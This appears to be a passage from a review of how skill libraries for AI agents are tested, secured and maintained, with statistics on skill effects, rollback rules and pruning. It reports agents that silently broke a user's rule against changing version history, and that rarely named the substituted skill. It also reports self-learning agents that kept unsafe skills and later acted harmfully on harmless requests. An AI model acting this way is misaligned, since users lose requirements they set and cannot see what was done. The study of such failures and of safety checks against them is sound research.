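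The estimates for individual skills are much less reliable. Each one compares about five runs with the skill to about seven without it. Wang and colleagues report that for over 90% of GPT-5.1's skills, the estimated effect varied by more than 0.40 between tasks, and they conclude that nearly every skill helps on some tasks and hurts on others. But their own simulation shows that with so few runs, the estimates would almost always vary that much even for skills with no effect. They calculate that using 50 random selections instead of 12 would raise the chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30 from 38.5% to 98%, but would take 750 runs instead of 180.

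ASSAY also can't identify which skills conflict with each other. Any two skills appear together in only about two of the 12 selections. If a skill does harm only when a specific other skill is present, the estimate will include about 40% of that harm, because the other skill is missing from the rest of the runs.

A simpler safeguard is to test each candidate inside the library it would join, as GRASP does. This can catch conflicts with existing skills. Later additions can create new conflicts, so the whole library needs to be retested from time to time.

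### Effects the score does not record

A gate that counts solved tasks treats two solutions as equal even if one breaks a rule the user cares about. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a project's skill for saving handoff notes forbids any change to the project's version history. With only that skill installed, the model saved the note and left the history alone. After they added a similar skill, the model used the new one instead and committed the work. It completed the task both times, so a pass-or-fail test would have scored both runs the same.

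Across the experiments, adding a similar skill reduced use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for an unrelated skill. Task completion did not fall, but the agents met an average of 5.6 percentage points fewer of the requirements that only the original skill contained. When an agent had used the other skill instead, its final reply named that skill in only 0.9% of runs, so users would rarely have noticed.

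Yan and colleagues also tested a small program that remedies this by blocking the agent's first attempt to open the competing skill. The agent switched to the original in 96% of cases. This works only if somebody has decided which skill the agent should use. To find such losses before release, developers would have to list the behaviours they need and score each one separately. Input token use belongs on that list too, since the learned skills that Zhou and colleagues tested increased it by about 16%.

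Safety can also get worse while usefulness improves. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write skills from their own completed tasks, some of which had a harmful goal. They tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods, all with the same underlying model. In 15 combinations, the agents completed more ordinary tasks than agents that learned no skills, but in 17 they completed more harmful tasks.

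In all 21 combinations, the agents saved at least one skill that a language-model judge rated unsafe. Mao and colleagues then started new sessions with only harmless requests, and in 15 combinations the agents still did something harmful in at least one session. The average rate of harm in the new sessions was 13.1% when some of the earlier tasks had been harmful and 1.5% when all of them had been harmless. The danger therefore comes mainly from learning from unsafe work that counted as a success. Some methods in the study don't test skills before accepting them, so these figures don't measure how often a validation gate accepts unsafe skills.

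Mao and colleagues compared several added checks for one agent, OpenClaw, with two learning methods. The table shows results for the harmless requests in the new sessions, with 150 task results per row.

| Added check | Harmful outcomes | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| Safety | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| Safety, with protection for useful steps | 5.3% | 52.0% |

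Even the check that considered only usefulness greatly reduced harm, perhaps because it removed many bad skills of every kind. The safety check halved the remaining harm, but that was a difference of only six results out of 150. Its effect on retrieval was clearer. Agents retrieved an unsafe skill in 8.7% of the new tasks with the safety check, compared with 30.7% with the usefulness check.

The safety check greatly reduced task completions because it also removed parts of skills that later tasks needed. The version in the last row accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a few harmless tasks, and this recovered most of the lost completions. Judging safety and usefulness separately therefore seems better than relying on either one. Rare harm is still hard to rule out with a small test, for the same reason that rare regressions are.

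### When a skill stops working later

A skill can also pass every check and fail months later because a website has changed, users bring different tasks, or somebody has upgraded the model. (GRASP's libraries usually helped other models, though sometimes less than a model's own library did.) Some systems therefore treat acceptance as provisional. Li describes the possible stages, which add up to roughly this procedure:

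1. A new skill enters the library on trial. The system records the evidence for accepting it and the version it replaces.
2. The system monitors the results when agents use the skill. After enough successful use, it promotes the skill to full status.
3. If results get worse, the system demotes the skill, for example by ranking it lower in searches or putting it in quarantine, where agents can't load it.
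4. If the replacement turns out to be worse than the old version, the system rolls back to the old one.

Most systems implement only some of these stages. The most specific rollback rule in Li's survey comes from PSN, a system that reorganises a network of skills. PSN reverses a change if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%.

With only three tasks, each scored as solved or failed, one extra failure triggers a rollback. If the old version solved all three, a new version that solves 90% of tasks would fail at least one of them 27% of the time, even if the old version's true success rate was also 90%. A new version that solves only 70% would still solve all three and be kept 34% of the time. The rule can catch a severe drop in performance, but it often reverses harmless changes and misses moderate damage.

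The best evidence on maintenance concerns pruning and merging, not rollback. Li cites a test of AutoRefine, a system that regularly removes and combines skills. Without this maintenance, its success on travel-planning tasks fell from 35.6% to 31.1%, while the library grew to 4.5 times the size. In a test of another system, SkillOps, turning off maintenance lowered success on ALFWorld from 79.5% to 71.9%. One likely reason is that agents struggle to find the right skill in a large library. In an experiment Li describes, selection accuracy was at least 96% with 16 to 32 skills but only 64% with 256.

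There is less evidence for demotion, which means retiring skills after harmful results. When Mao and colleagues removed demotion from their safety system, retrieval of unsafe skills doubled from 8.7% to 17.3% of the new tasks, but harmful outcomes rose only from 4.0% to 5.3%, an increase of two out of 150 tasks. Completion of harmless requests rose by 20 percentage points, so demotion had also removed many useful skills.

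Li reports, without giving figures, that PSN loses its advantage when its trial period is removed. Li also notes that some proposals for auditing and recording changes describe only a design, without benchmark results. Tests of the whole procedure under realistic change are mostly missing. Li recommends tracking a library over time while the tasks shift, then repeating the run with maintenance switched off.

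If a skill's success rate drops after release, the tasks may have become harder. Sending a random share of tasks to the old version would provide a fair comparison, provided that somebody can tell which tasks succeeded. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% at two standard errors would take about 150 tasks per version. For a skill used 20 times a week, with tasks split evenly between the versions, that would take 15 weeks.
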